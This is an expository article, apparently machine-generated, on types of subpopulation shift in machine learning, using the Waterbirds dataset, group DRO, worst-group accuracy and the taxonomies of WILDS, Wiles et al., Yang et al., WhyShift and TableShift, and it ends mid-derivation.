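# Types of subpopulation shift and the benchmark suites that test group robustness

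## Groups, subpopulation shift and worst-group accuracy

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of different groups between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it is later used on. For example, a hospital might train a classifier on X-rays of mostly young patients and then use it in a clinic where most patients are old. X-rays within each age group look the same as before, and only the mix differs. The classifier's accuracy can still fall sharply, because its high accuracy on the original mix came mainly from young patients. Researchers study the problem on a fairly small set of shared datasets. Waterbirds, one of the most common, is simple enough to introduce the main terms.

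### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenery from another. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

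The task in Waterbirds is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the label, which the model has to predict, is the kind of bird. The background is an attribute, a property of the input other than its label. A group, or subpopulation, consists of the examples that share a label, an attribute value or, most often, a combination of the two. Waterbirds has four groups because it has two labels and two backgrounds. The table lists the group sizes among the 4,795 training images, as reported in *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024). The accuracies in the fourth column are invented for illustration.

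| Group | Training images | Share | Invented accuracy | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% | 72.2 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 75% | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 25% | 0.3 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% | 20.9 |

(Two other papers print the same four counts with the kinds of bird swapped: Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, and Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. The creators of the dataset give the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land, which agrees with the table.)

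The invented model scores 96.3% on average but misclassifies three out of four waterbirds on land. Even a model that misclassified all 56 of them could reach 98.8% if it made no other mistakes. Real models show a similar gap between average and worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the usual way, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

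The test set has a different mix from the training set, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. The dataset's creators balanced the backgrounds because a test set with the training proportions would have held too few waterbirds on land for a reliable measurement. They then calculated their average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. With the test set's own shares, the invented model would score 81.0% instead of 96.3%. Its accuracy within each group is the same in both calculations, so the whole drop of 15 points comes from the change in mix.

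### Subpopulation shift as a change of weights

The usual formal definition treats each dataset as a mixture. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of images and labels within group $g$. The training and test distributions are then

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g,$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are the groups' shares, and each set of weights adds up to one. Under subpopulation shift the two sets of weights differ while every $P_g$ stays the same. For Waterbirds, in the order of the table, the training weights are 0.730, 0.038, 0.012 and 0.220, and the test weights 0.389, 0.389, 0.111 and 0.111. This formulation has been stable for years. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, used it for a benchmark of shifts from real applications, and Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation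 of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, still define the problem in the same way.

Keeping $P_g$ fixed is a restrictive assumption, which *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) states explicitly. If the test photographs came from a worse camera, or if the waterbirds on land belonged to species absent from the training set, the contents of the groups would change along with their shares, and new weights alone could not describe the shift.

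### From every possible mix to the worst group

Whoever trains the model seldom knows how much weight each group will have in the test data. One response is to look for the model with the lowest loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, under the least favourable mix of groups. There are infinitely many possible mixes, but a model's worst-case loss can be found by comparing its losses on a few groups.

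Write $R_g(f)$ for the average loss of model $f$ on group $g$. Because the groups themselves do not change, the loss on a test set with weights $\beta$ is a weighted average of the group losses:

$$R_\beta(f) = \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f).$$

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Replacing every $R_g(f)$ by the largest of them can only raise the sum, and since the weights add up to one, the sum then equals that largest loss:

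$$\sum_g \beta_g R_g(f) \le \sum_g \beta_g \max_{g'} R_{g'}(f) = \max_{g'} R_{g'}(f).$$

One choice of weights reaches this ceiling, namely the one that gives the worst group a weight of one and all other groups zero. The loss under the least favourable mix is therefore exactly the loss on the worst group. This holds for every model, so the search for the best model has the same target on both sides:

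$$\min_f \max_\beta \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f) = \min_f \max_g R_g(f).$$

The invented model, for example, has error rates of 1%, 25%, 75% and 5% in the four groups. Its overall error is 3.7% with the training set's group weights, 19.0% with the test set's weights and 26.5% with equal weights. The overall error cannot exceed 75% under any weights, and it reaches 75% only if the test set consists entirely of waterbirds on land.

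The obvious objection to the worst-group target is that such a test set is unlikely. Someone who knew roughly what mix of groups to expect could weight the training groups to match and would do better on that mix. The argument for the worst-group target is that the mix is unknown. Sagawa and colleagues add that using a few groups chosen from prior knowledge limits the pessimism. Guarding against every distribution within some distance of the training data may mean preparing for implausible shifts. They call training on the worst-group loss group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Their algorithm keeps a running weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training.

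The corresponding score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, write it as

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_g \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[f(x) = y].$$

If the loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, the worst-group loss is one minus the worst-group accuracy. Training needs a smoother loss that also depends on the model's confidence, so researchers minimize that loss and report worst-group accuracy. This accuracy has become the standard score in the field, but it doesn't measure some things that matter in use, such as how reliable a model's stated confidence is.

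### Why ordinary training neglects small groups

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the model with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples and takes no account of groups. Sorting the same sum by group shows what this implies:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat{R}_g(f),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $n_g$ the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\hat{R}_g$ the average loss on them. Each group counts in proportion to its size. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight. Suppose a change to the model corrected 28 of these 56 images, lifting the group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. If the same change spoiled 28 of the 3,498 landbirds on land, a loss of 0.8 points there, average accuracy would stay where it was.

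*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) contains a short proof that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. If a model has the lowest possible average loss, any other model with different group losses must do worse on at least one group. Otherwise, it would do better on some groups and no worse on the rest, so its average loss would be lower, which is impossible. Reducing the worst group's loss therefore raises the loss on at least one other group, at least for a fixed family of models and an exact minimizer.

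Large neural networks complicate this account because they can fit the whole training set. The ResNet-50 with 60.0% worst-group accuracy on test images classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its training loss was close to zero in all groups, so it was not reducing the loss in one group at the expense of another. Idrissi and colleagues illustrate a likely mechanism with a small artificial example. The model uses the easy feature, which works for most of the data, and memorizes the exceptions by their incidental noise, which does not help it classify new exceptions.

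The trade-off returns when something prevents the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large network weights. Under ERM, worst-group accuracy then fell to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%. With the same penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.5% on the training images and 84.6% on the test images, with an average test accuracy of 96.6%. Improving worst-group accuracy therefore did not lower average test accuracy here. This does not contradict the proof, which concerns exact minimizers of the average loss and not networks fitted to a finite sample.

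Kirichenko and colleagues tested how group proportions affect worst-group accuracy by training a ResNet-50 with ERM on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how strongly bird type was associated with background. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when half the birds appeared on their usual background. It fell to 73.8% at the standard 95%, and to 38.4% at 100%, where the two small groups are absent from the training data. When the same three models were tested on birds against a plain grey background, worst-group accuracy was about 94% for each. The models had therefore learned what the birds look like, even from the most imbalanced data, but made errors because they also gave weight to the background.

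ERM's score on Waterbirds also varies. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% on the worst group, with the same type of network, by choosing the training settings and stopping point according to worst-group accuracy on validation data. That is 64 points higher than the 21.3% above, which also came from ERM, so a new method's lead over ERM depends heavily on which ERM result it is compared with.

Newer kinds of model have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues tested TabPFN-3, a pretrained model for tables that bases each prediction on labelled examples supplied with the query. In their simulation, two majority groups each made up 45% of these examples and two minority groups each made up 5%, while the test data held all four in equal parts. Accuracy was about 66% averaged over the groups and about 31% on the worst group. The model gave examples from the query's own group a median weight of 0.97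 for majority queries but only 0.23 for minority queries, so its predictions for minority cases typically relied mostly on examples from other groups.

### What counts as a group

So far we have used the four groups of Waterbirds, but one could also group the images by label alone, which gives 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, or by background alone, which gives 3,554 images on land and 1,241 on water. With the training counts as weights, the invented model has a worst-group accuracy of 91.5% when the images are grouped by label and 92.0% when they are grouped by background. The group with 25% accuracy is visible only when the images are grouped by both.

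Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, point out that different ways of defining groups lead to different fields of research. Defining groups by label leads to class-imbalanced learning, the long-standing problem of recognizing categories with few examples. If groups are defined by an attribute such as a patient's sex or ethnicity, the worst-group target coincides with minimax fairness, whose goal is the best possible result for the worst-off demographic group. Defining groups by combinations of label and attribute leads to shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature, such as the background, that accompanies the label in most of the training data but is unrelated to the label's meaning. Most work on subpopulation shift has dealt with this last setting.

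Training on groups can help even when the groups are not exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the label is blond or dark hair and the attribute is sex. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In place of sex, they supplied a stand-in, whether the person wore lipstick, and four attributes of no special relevance, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO on the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

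Definitions also differ on whether every test group must appear in the training data. Koh and colleagues use the term "subpopulation shift" only when every one does. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses it for groups entirely absent from training, as when a model whose training images of dogs show only poodles and terriers must recognize a Dalmatian as a dog. In the mixture notation, such a group has a training weight of zero, so reweighting the training examples cannot add it, and group DRO has no loss to minimize for it.

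Yang and colleagues distinguish four types of subpopulation shift: spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance and attribute generalization. A method that gives rare labels more weight may not help when the background is misleading, and a method that needs examples from every group cannot be used when one group has none. A good score on Waterbirds is evidence about the kind of shift that Waterbirds contains. Finding out whether it is also evidence about the other kinds requires knowing which kind each dataset tests and whether the methods that do best on one dataset also do best on the rest.

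## How the main taxonomies divide subpopulation shift

Researchers use several schemes besides the division into four types, and papers can use different names for the shift in the same dataset. The schemes differ mainly in what they assume stays the same between training and test: the contents of each domain, how attributes produce an input, or the relation between an input and its label.

### Seen and unseen domains in WILDS

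In WILDS, the benchmark of ten datasets from 2020, every example carries a domain. This is a recorded fact about the example, such as the hospital that prepared a tissue slide, the camera that took a photograph or the demographic group that an online comment mentions. Domains take the place of groups in the mixture described earlier, and Koh and colleagues sort shifts by which domains have a share above zero:

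- **Domain generalization:** no test domain occurs in the training data, as when a model learns from slides of some hospitals and has to work at another.
- **Subpopulation shift:** every test domain also occurs in the training data, but the proportions differ.

The usual goal in domain generalization is a low average error on the test data, while in subpopulation shift it is a low error on the worst test domain. Five of the ten WILDS datasets test domain generalization alone. Only CivilComments, a dataset for recognizing toxic comments, tests subpopulation shift alone. The other four combine the two. For example, the test images in FMoW, a collection of satellite images, come from later years than the training images but from the same regions.

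Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. A domain with three training images counts as seen, although a model can hardly learn more about it than about an unseen one. A test set that mixes seen and unseen domains fits neither definition exactly. David, Kundaje and colleagues list how to categorize all these shifts among the open problems in *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, the slides of a talk on WILDS.

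This scheme gives the label no special role, so whether a spurious correlation counts as subpopulation shift depends on how the domains are defined. Suppose the domains of Waterbirds are its two backgrounds. Waterbirds appear in 1,057 of the 1,241 training images with water backgrounds (85%), but in only 642 of the 2,897 such test images (22%). The contents of the water domain have changed, so a mixture of fixed domains no longer describes the data. It does if each combination of background and bird type is its own domain. Some later work, such as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), keeps the WILDS split but describes subpopulation shift as the presence of spurious features that correlate with the label, which excludes a shift in class proportions alone.

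Knowing that the proportions differ is also not enough to tell how much harm the shift does. For a fixed model, in the notation used earlier for group weights and losses, the change in average loss is

$$R_{\text{test}}(f) - R_{\text{train}}(f) = \sum_g (\beta_g - \alpha_g)\,R_g(f).$$

Kim and colleagues show that the effect depends on how far the proportions move, how much the group losses differ, and whether the weight moves towards groups with high losses. Because the changes in weight add up to zero, the loss can rise by at most the total weight that moves times the gap between the highest and lowest group loss. For the invented Waterbirds model, 45% of the weight moves and the error rates span 74 points, so the error can rise by at most about 33 points. It rose by only 15 because most of the weight moved to landbirds on water, where the error was 25%.

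### Attributes and a fixed generator

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, replaced the single domain with a list of attributes $y^1, \dots, y^K$ and made the label one of them. In a collection of coloured shapes, for instance, both colour and shape are attributes, and either could be the label. Hidden factors $z$, which stand for everything that goes into the making of an image, give rise to the attributes and to the input $x$:

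$$z \sim p(z), \qquad y^i \sim p(y^i \mid z), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid z).$$

To get the distribution of what one can observe, multiply these together and integrate over $z$. By Bayes' rule, $p(z)\,p(y^{1:K} \mid z)$ equals $p(y^{1:K})\,p(z \mid y^{1:K})$, and the factor without $z$ moves out of the integral:

$$p(x, y^{1:K}) = \int p(z)\,p(y^{1:K} \mid z)\,p(x \mid z)\,dz = p(y^{1:K}) \int p(z \mid y^{1:K})\,p(x \mid z)\,dz = p(y^{1:K})\,p(x \mid y^{1:K}).$$

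Any distribution factorizes this way. The substantive assumption is that the generator, $p(x \mid y^{1:K})$, is the same in training and test data, so only the distribution of attributes changes. If each full combination of attribute values is a group, the test distribution is again a mixture of the same group distributions with new weights.

The assumption has a practical consequence. Since the generator cancels,

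$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x, y^{1:K})}{p_{\text{train}}(x, y^{1:K})} = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(y^{1:K})}{p_{\text{train}}(y^{1:K})},$$

and resampling the training examples by their attribute values is enough to imitate the test distribution, as long as every combination occurs in training. Someone who can approximate the generator can also produce new examples of rare combinations, which is how Wiles and colleagues interpret data augmentation.

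They take the test distribution to be uniform over all attribute values and define three shifts against it. With a label $y$ and one other attribute $a$, the joint distribution is $p(y \mid a)\,p(a)$, and the shifts act on its two factors:

- **Spurious correlation** changes $p(y \mid a)$. Label and attribute go together in the training data but are independent in the test data.
- **Low-data drift** changes $p(a)$. Some attribute values are much rarer in training than in test data.
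- **Unseen data shift** also changes $p(a)$, but some values that occur in the test data have a training probability of exactly zero. Wiles and colleagues treat it as a special case of low-data drift. They require at least two values of the attribute in the training data, so that a model has a chance to learn that the attribute does not matter.

Together the two factors can describe any shift in these two variables, but they fit class imbalance badly. Suppose label and background are independent, so that $p(y \mid a) = p(y)$, and one label becomes rare. Only $p(y \mid a)$ changes, which is the factor assigned to spurious correlation, even though label and background are still uncorrelated. The taxonomy has no separate name for class imbalance, so it has to be expressed as low-data drift in the label.

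### Core features, attributes and classes

Yang and colleagues give class proportions a separate term. Their framework goes back to *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on data in which a few labels have most of the examples. Tang and colleagues pointed out that attributes are just as uneven within a label, and stay uneven even when every label has the same number of images.

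The framework splits an input into two parts, $x = (x_{\text{core}}, a)$. The core features $x_{\text{core}}$ are the parts of an input that indicate its label in every setting, such as the shape of the bird. The attributes $a$ are everything else, such as the background. The derivation starts from Bayes' rule for the probability that a classifier should give to label $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}\,P(y).$$

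Replace $x$ with its two parts:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}, a \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}}, a)}\,P(y).$$

The chain rule of probability splits the numerator into $P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)\,P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ and the denominator into $P(x_{\text{core}})\,P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$. Pairing the factors gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}.$$

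The core term and the class term multiply to $P(y \mid x_{\text{core}})$, the probability of the label given the core features alone. The attribute term is therefore the factor by which the attribute raises or lowers that probability. If it is 1, the background provides no information about the label beyond what the bird provides.

Tang and colleagues grouped all effects in the attribute term under one heading, attribute bias. Yang and colleagues later divided it into three types and added class imbalance. In the table, $a'$ is a rare attribute value and $y'$ is a rare label.

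| Type | In training data | In test data | Effect that Yang and colleagues derive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$ | Both sides equal | More confidence in $y$ whenever $a$ is present |
| Attribute imbalance | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ | Both sides equal | Less confidence in the right label when $a'$ is present |
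| Class imbalance | $P(y) \gg P(y')$ | Both sides equal | More confidence in common labels |
| Attribute generalization | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ for unseen values | Above zero for all values | The model has to rely on core features |

The definition of attribute imbalance assumes even class proportions, to separate the effects of attribute imbalance and class imbalance, while the definition of attribute generalization makes no assumption about them. The taxonomy treats these types as basic units, and real datasets are expected to contain several at once.

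### When the core features settle the label

The formula is an identity, but the conclusions Yang and colleagues draw from it need further premises. The objections in this and the next two subsections are derived from the formula, except where a source is cited.

Suppose the core features settle the label completely, as a clear view of a gull settles that it is a waterbird. Once $x_{\text{core}}$ is given, the label is no longer uncertain, so conditioning on it changes nothing:

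$$P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = P(a \mid x_{\text{core}}).$$

The attribute term is then 1 for the correct label, however strongly birds and backgrounds are correlated in the training data. So the inequality that defines spurious correlation can never hold, and the best possible classifier ignores the background.

The account therefore holds only if the core features leave some doubt about the class, and the amount of doubt matters. For example, in Waterbirds, 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds are on land. If the background depends only on the type of bird, and the core features alone make a bird 99% likely to be a waterbird, a land background lowers this to 84%. If the core features make it only 90% likely, the land background lowers it to 32%, and the classifier mislabels a waterbird on land.

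The examples that Tang and colleagues use involve this kind of doubt. Their core feature for a tractor is a wheel, which a harvester also has, so a field in the background can tip the prediction towards "tractor". *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states this premise explicitly. In its model, the core attribute always equals the label, but the classifier sees only a noisy measurement of it, normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label. The other attribute can contribute less when the noisy measurements separate the two labels more clearly.

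Doubt can also come from the network rather than the image. The networks that Kirichenko and colleagues tested still made some errors on plain grey backgrounds, so their learned bird features were good but imperfect. On this reading, $x_{\text{core}}$ stands for the features that a particular network has extracted. The size of the attribute term then depends on both the network and the dataset, and the amount of spurious correlation in the same images could differ between two models.

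In the model of Pan and colleagues, the shares of the four groups add up to one, so three numbers describe every possible mix. Pan and colleagues use the share of one label and, within each label, the share of examples whose attribute matches the label. One can convert these into the share of one label, the share of one attribute value and the difference in attribute frequency between the labels. An uneven label share is class imbalance, an uneven attribute share is attribute imbalance, and a difference in attribute frequency between the labels is a spurious correlation. In this simple case, the three types cover every departure from an even mix. Attribute generalization is the extreme at which some groups have a share of zero.

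An uneven mix of training data does not always lower accuracy much. When Pan and colleagues made the core attribute and the other attribute equally easy to read, evenly mixed training data gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the groups. A tenth of all the mixes on their grid reached at least 91.8%.

### When class proportions change

Yang and colleagues set the core term aside on the grounds that core features are invariant. But its denominator is

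$$P(x_{\text{core}}) = \sum_y P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)\,P(y),$$

which contains the class proportions. Even if waterbirds look exactly the same in both datasets, the core term changes when they become more common. If the core features settle the label, the core term for the correct label is exactly $1/P(y)$. Raising the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50% lowers it from about 4.3 to 2, which cancels the rise in the class term, and $P(y \mid x)$ stays at 1. The denominator of the attribute term, $P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$, is also an average over labels and can change for the same reason.

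Comparing two labels removes the problem, because the denominators are the same for both:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y' \mid x)} = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y')} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid y', x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(y)}{P(y')}.$$

In this form a change in class proportions affects only the last factor, as Yang and colleagues intended.

Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, also work with odds. They assume that the distribution of the other features, given the label and the group, is the same in training and test data. This is the fixed generator of Wiles and colleagues in statistical dress. For labels 1 and 0, the logarithm of the odds then changes between training and test by

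$$\log\frac{P_{\text{test}}(1 \mid a)}{P_{\text{test}}(0 \mid a)} - \log\frac{P_{\text{train}}(1 \mid a)}{P_{\text{train}}(0 \mid a)}.$$

Only the odds of the label among examples with the same attribute value matter. Cheng and colleagues note that the change in these odds between training and test data is zero under covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes, and the same for every group under label shift, where only the class proportions change. In the general case, the change depends on the group. This case includes spurious correlations, because a water background should raise the odds of a waterbird in the training data but not in the test data.

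Contrary to what the table suggests, attribute imbalance alone does not change the odds of the label given the attribute. If a background is equally rare for both kinds of bird, the numerator and denominator of the attribute term in Yang and colleagues' formula shrink together, and their ratio stays at 1. The loss of confidence that they derive requires the attribute to be rarer with one label than with others. Tang and colleagues include this condition in their example, where a classifier is less sure of a brown dove than of a white one if white feathers are more frequent among doves than among other classes. Without this condition, attribute imbalance can still hurt learning, because a network that has seen few examples with the rare attribute may estimate the right prediction badly.

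### Core features that vary, and attributes that go together

Invariance of the core features can mean two things. Tang and colleagues assume that $P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)$ is the same in training and test data. A mixture of fixed groups requires instead that $P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y, a)$ is the same. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which only the second assumption holds. A disease may cause more severe symptoms in children and old people than in other adults. If the test population is older than the training population, the typical symptoms of the disease change overall but stay the same within each age group. The two assumptions agree only if core features do not depend on the attribute among examples with the same label, which is true for images of birds pasted onto backgrounds but doubtful for patients.

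When an input has several attributes, Yang and colleagues break up the attribute term into one factor for each:

$$\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} = \prod_i \frac{P(a_i \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a_i \mid x_{\text{core}})}.$$

To do so they assume that the attributes are independent of one another, both with and without knowledge of the label. If two attributes always occur together, the product counts the same evidence twice. A more awkward difficulty arises when there are two spurious attributes. Suppose waterbirds tend to appear on water and also in fog, and that water and fog are unrelated within each kind of bird. Then water and fog still go together in the collection as a whole, because both are signs of a waterbird. With two labels, the covariance between the attributes is

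$$\operatorname{Cov}(a_1, a_2 \mid x_{\text{core}}) = p\,(1-p)\,\delta_1\,\delta_2,$$

where $p = P(y \mid x_{\text{core}})$ and $\delta_i$ is the difference in the frequency of attribute $i$ between the labels. It is zero only if the core features settle the label or at least one attribute is unrelated to it. The product formula is thus inconsistent with having two spurious correlations at once. The comparison of odds needs only independence within each label, which is a weaker demand but still not a safe one for facts such as a patient's age and hospital.

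Tang and colleagues explicitly make no independence assumption. Yang and colleagues support theirs by citing Wiles and colleagues, who assume that attributes are independent in the test data but allow any correlation between them in training.

### Changes in X and changes in Y given X

Researchers who work with tabular data tend to ask whether the inputs or their relation to the label has changed, without reference to groups. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes the joint distribution as $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ and distinguishes X-shifts, which change the first factor, from Y|X-shifts, which change the second. Its test suite, WhyShift, covers five tabular datasets, mostly with shifts between places.

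Liu and colleagues expect Y|X-shifts to be uncommon in image data. People label images by looking at them, so the same picture gets the same label everywhere unless they label carelessly. Tabular data, however, often lacks variables that affect the label. Two people with the same age, education and occupation may have different incomes in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ, and no column records that difference.

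To tell the two apart, they use a method that compares source and target on the inputs that are common in both. If $p$ and $q$ are the two input densities, the comparison gives each input a weight in proportion to $pq/(p+q)$, which is small wherever either density is small. A difference in the best predictions that remains on these shared inputs cannot come from a change in $P(X)$. For an income model moved from California to Puerto Rico, the method attributed 89% of a 10.3-point drop in accuracy to a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. For a shift from younger to older Californians, which Liu and colleagues constructed by resampling, it attributed none of an 11.2-point drop to that cause. Among 169 pairs of places or periods with a drop of more than 8 points, Y|X-shifts accounted for over half the drop in 87% of cases. (The paper's introduction puts the share at 80%.)

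Groups fit into this language in a way that depends on what the table records. For an attribute $a$ that is missing from $x$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(y \mid x, a)\,P(a \mid x).$$

If the features omit an attribute, a change in the mix of its values can change $P(y \mid x)$, even if everything within each group stays the same. If the attribute is included as a feature and the odds of the label within each attribute value are stable, the same change is a pure X-shift. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest collecting the missing variable as one remedy. The distinction matters because a single model may be right everywhere under an X-shift, while under a Y|X-shift a model that does well in one place may have to do worse in another.

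The demographic groups in some well-known tabular datasets seem to pose the easier problem. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest group, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women. The gap in error rate between these models and the best model for the target group was smaller than in most of the study's own settings. The vocabulary remains in use. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) applies the same division to 7,650 pairs of places, and the WhyShift paper, last revised in August 2025, is now titled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*.

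In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) distinguish covariate shift, a change in $p(x)$, from label shift, a change in $p(y)$, and concept shift, a change in $p(y \mid x)$. They expect nearly all real shifts to mix the three. Across the benchmark's 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and the models tested, label shift had a correlation of about 0.7 with the size of the gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, while covariate shift and concept shift had no clear relation to the gap. Label shift and accuracy on familiar data together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data.

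This contradicts WhyShift only in part. Since $p(y) = \sum_x p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$, label proportions cannot change unless $p(x)$ or $p(y \mid x)$ does, so label shift always involves a change in at least one of them. If the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, the odds of the label change by a constant factor, and Liu and colleagues would count this as a Y|X-shift wherever the inputs leave the label uncertain. The two papers' results still differ on whether a measured change in $p(y \mid x)$ goes with a large loss of accuracy. The choice of settings may explain some of the difference. Both suites have an income task with a geographic shift, but the gap was only 1.3 points in TableShift, while Liu and colleagues chose Puerto Rico to help cover a wide range of Y|X-shifts.

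### How the terms correspond

The table applies when the inputs determine the attribute but don't fully determine the label. If they fully determine the label, every row is an X-shift in Liu and colleagues' terms.

| What changes | WILDS | Wiles and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | WhyShift | TableShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association of label and attribute | Subpopulation shift, if domains combine both | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | Y given X, usually X too | Concept shift, usually with covariate shift |
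| Shares of attribute values | Subpopulation shift | Low-data drift | Attribute imbalance | X | Covariate shift |
| Shares of labels | Subpopulation shift, if domains include the label | Low-data drift in the label | Class imbalance | Y given X, usually X too | Label shift |
| Attribute value missing from training | Domain generalization, if all test values are new | Unseen data shift | Attribute generalization | X | Covariate shift |
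| Only a combination of label and attribute missing | No exact match | Extreme spurious correlation | Attribute generalization | Y given X, usually X too | Concept shift, usually with covariate shift |
| Contents of a group | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | X, Y given X or both | Covariate shift, concept shift or both |

The WILDS scheme works with any recorded domain and doesn't require a theory of which features are core. It can also handle a very large number of domains, as in a WILDS dataset that sorts molecules into 120,084 domains by chemical scaffold. The scheme ties each kind of shift to a goal for the model, which the other schemes don't do.

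Wiles and colleagues' framework can describe a correlation between two non-label attributes, such as camera and time of day in wildlife photographs. Yang and colleagues assume that attributes are independent, which rules out such a correlation. A single list of domains can include each combination of attribute values but has no term for the correlation. Yang and colleagues' scheme has the advantage of a separate term for class imbalance and a predicted effect on the classifier for each type of shift, although the prediction for attribute imbalance needs the extra condition given above.

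WhyShift can detect a change caused by an unrecorded variable, which schemes based on known groups cannot represent until someone names the missing attribute. The label-shift measure in TableShift needs even less information because it uses only the labels. On its own, it cannot show whether class proportions changed within otherwise stable groups or because the mix of patients or regions changed.

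## Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance told apart

Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance are all uneven mixes of groups, but they affect a classifier differently. To see how, suppose a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in blurred photographs, and only the group sizes change. The background is either water or land. The bird's shape is the only core cue, and it indicates the right label 80% of the time in every group, whatever the background.

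### One cue and three uneven mixes

In each uneven mix in the table, two groups each have 47.5% of the training images and the other two each have 2.5%. The mixes differ only in which groups are rare.

| Group | Even mix | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 25% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
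| Landbirds on water | 25% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| Landbirds on land | 25% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Under spurious correlation, the background matches the bird in 95% of the images. Under attribute imbalance, 95% of the birds of each kind are on land. Under class imbalance, 95% of the birds are landbirds, spread evenly over the two backgrounds.

Take a bird whose shape indicates its true label $y$, and let $y'$ be the other label. The shape contributes odds of 0.80 to 0.20, or 4. The background and the class proportions contribute one factor each, and these two factors multiply to a ratio of group shares:

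$$\frac{P(y \mid \text{shape}, a)}{P(y' \mid \text{shape}, a)} = 4 \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a \mid y')} \cdot \frac{P(y)}{P(y')} = 4 \cdot \frac{P(y, a)}{P(y', a)}.$$

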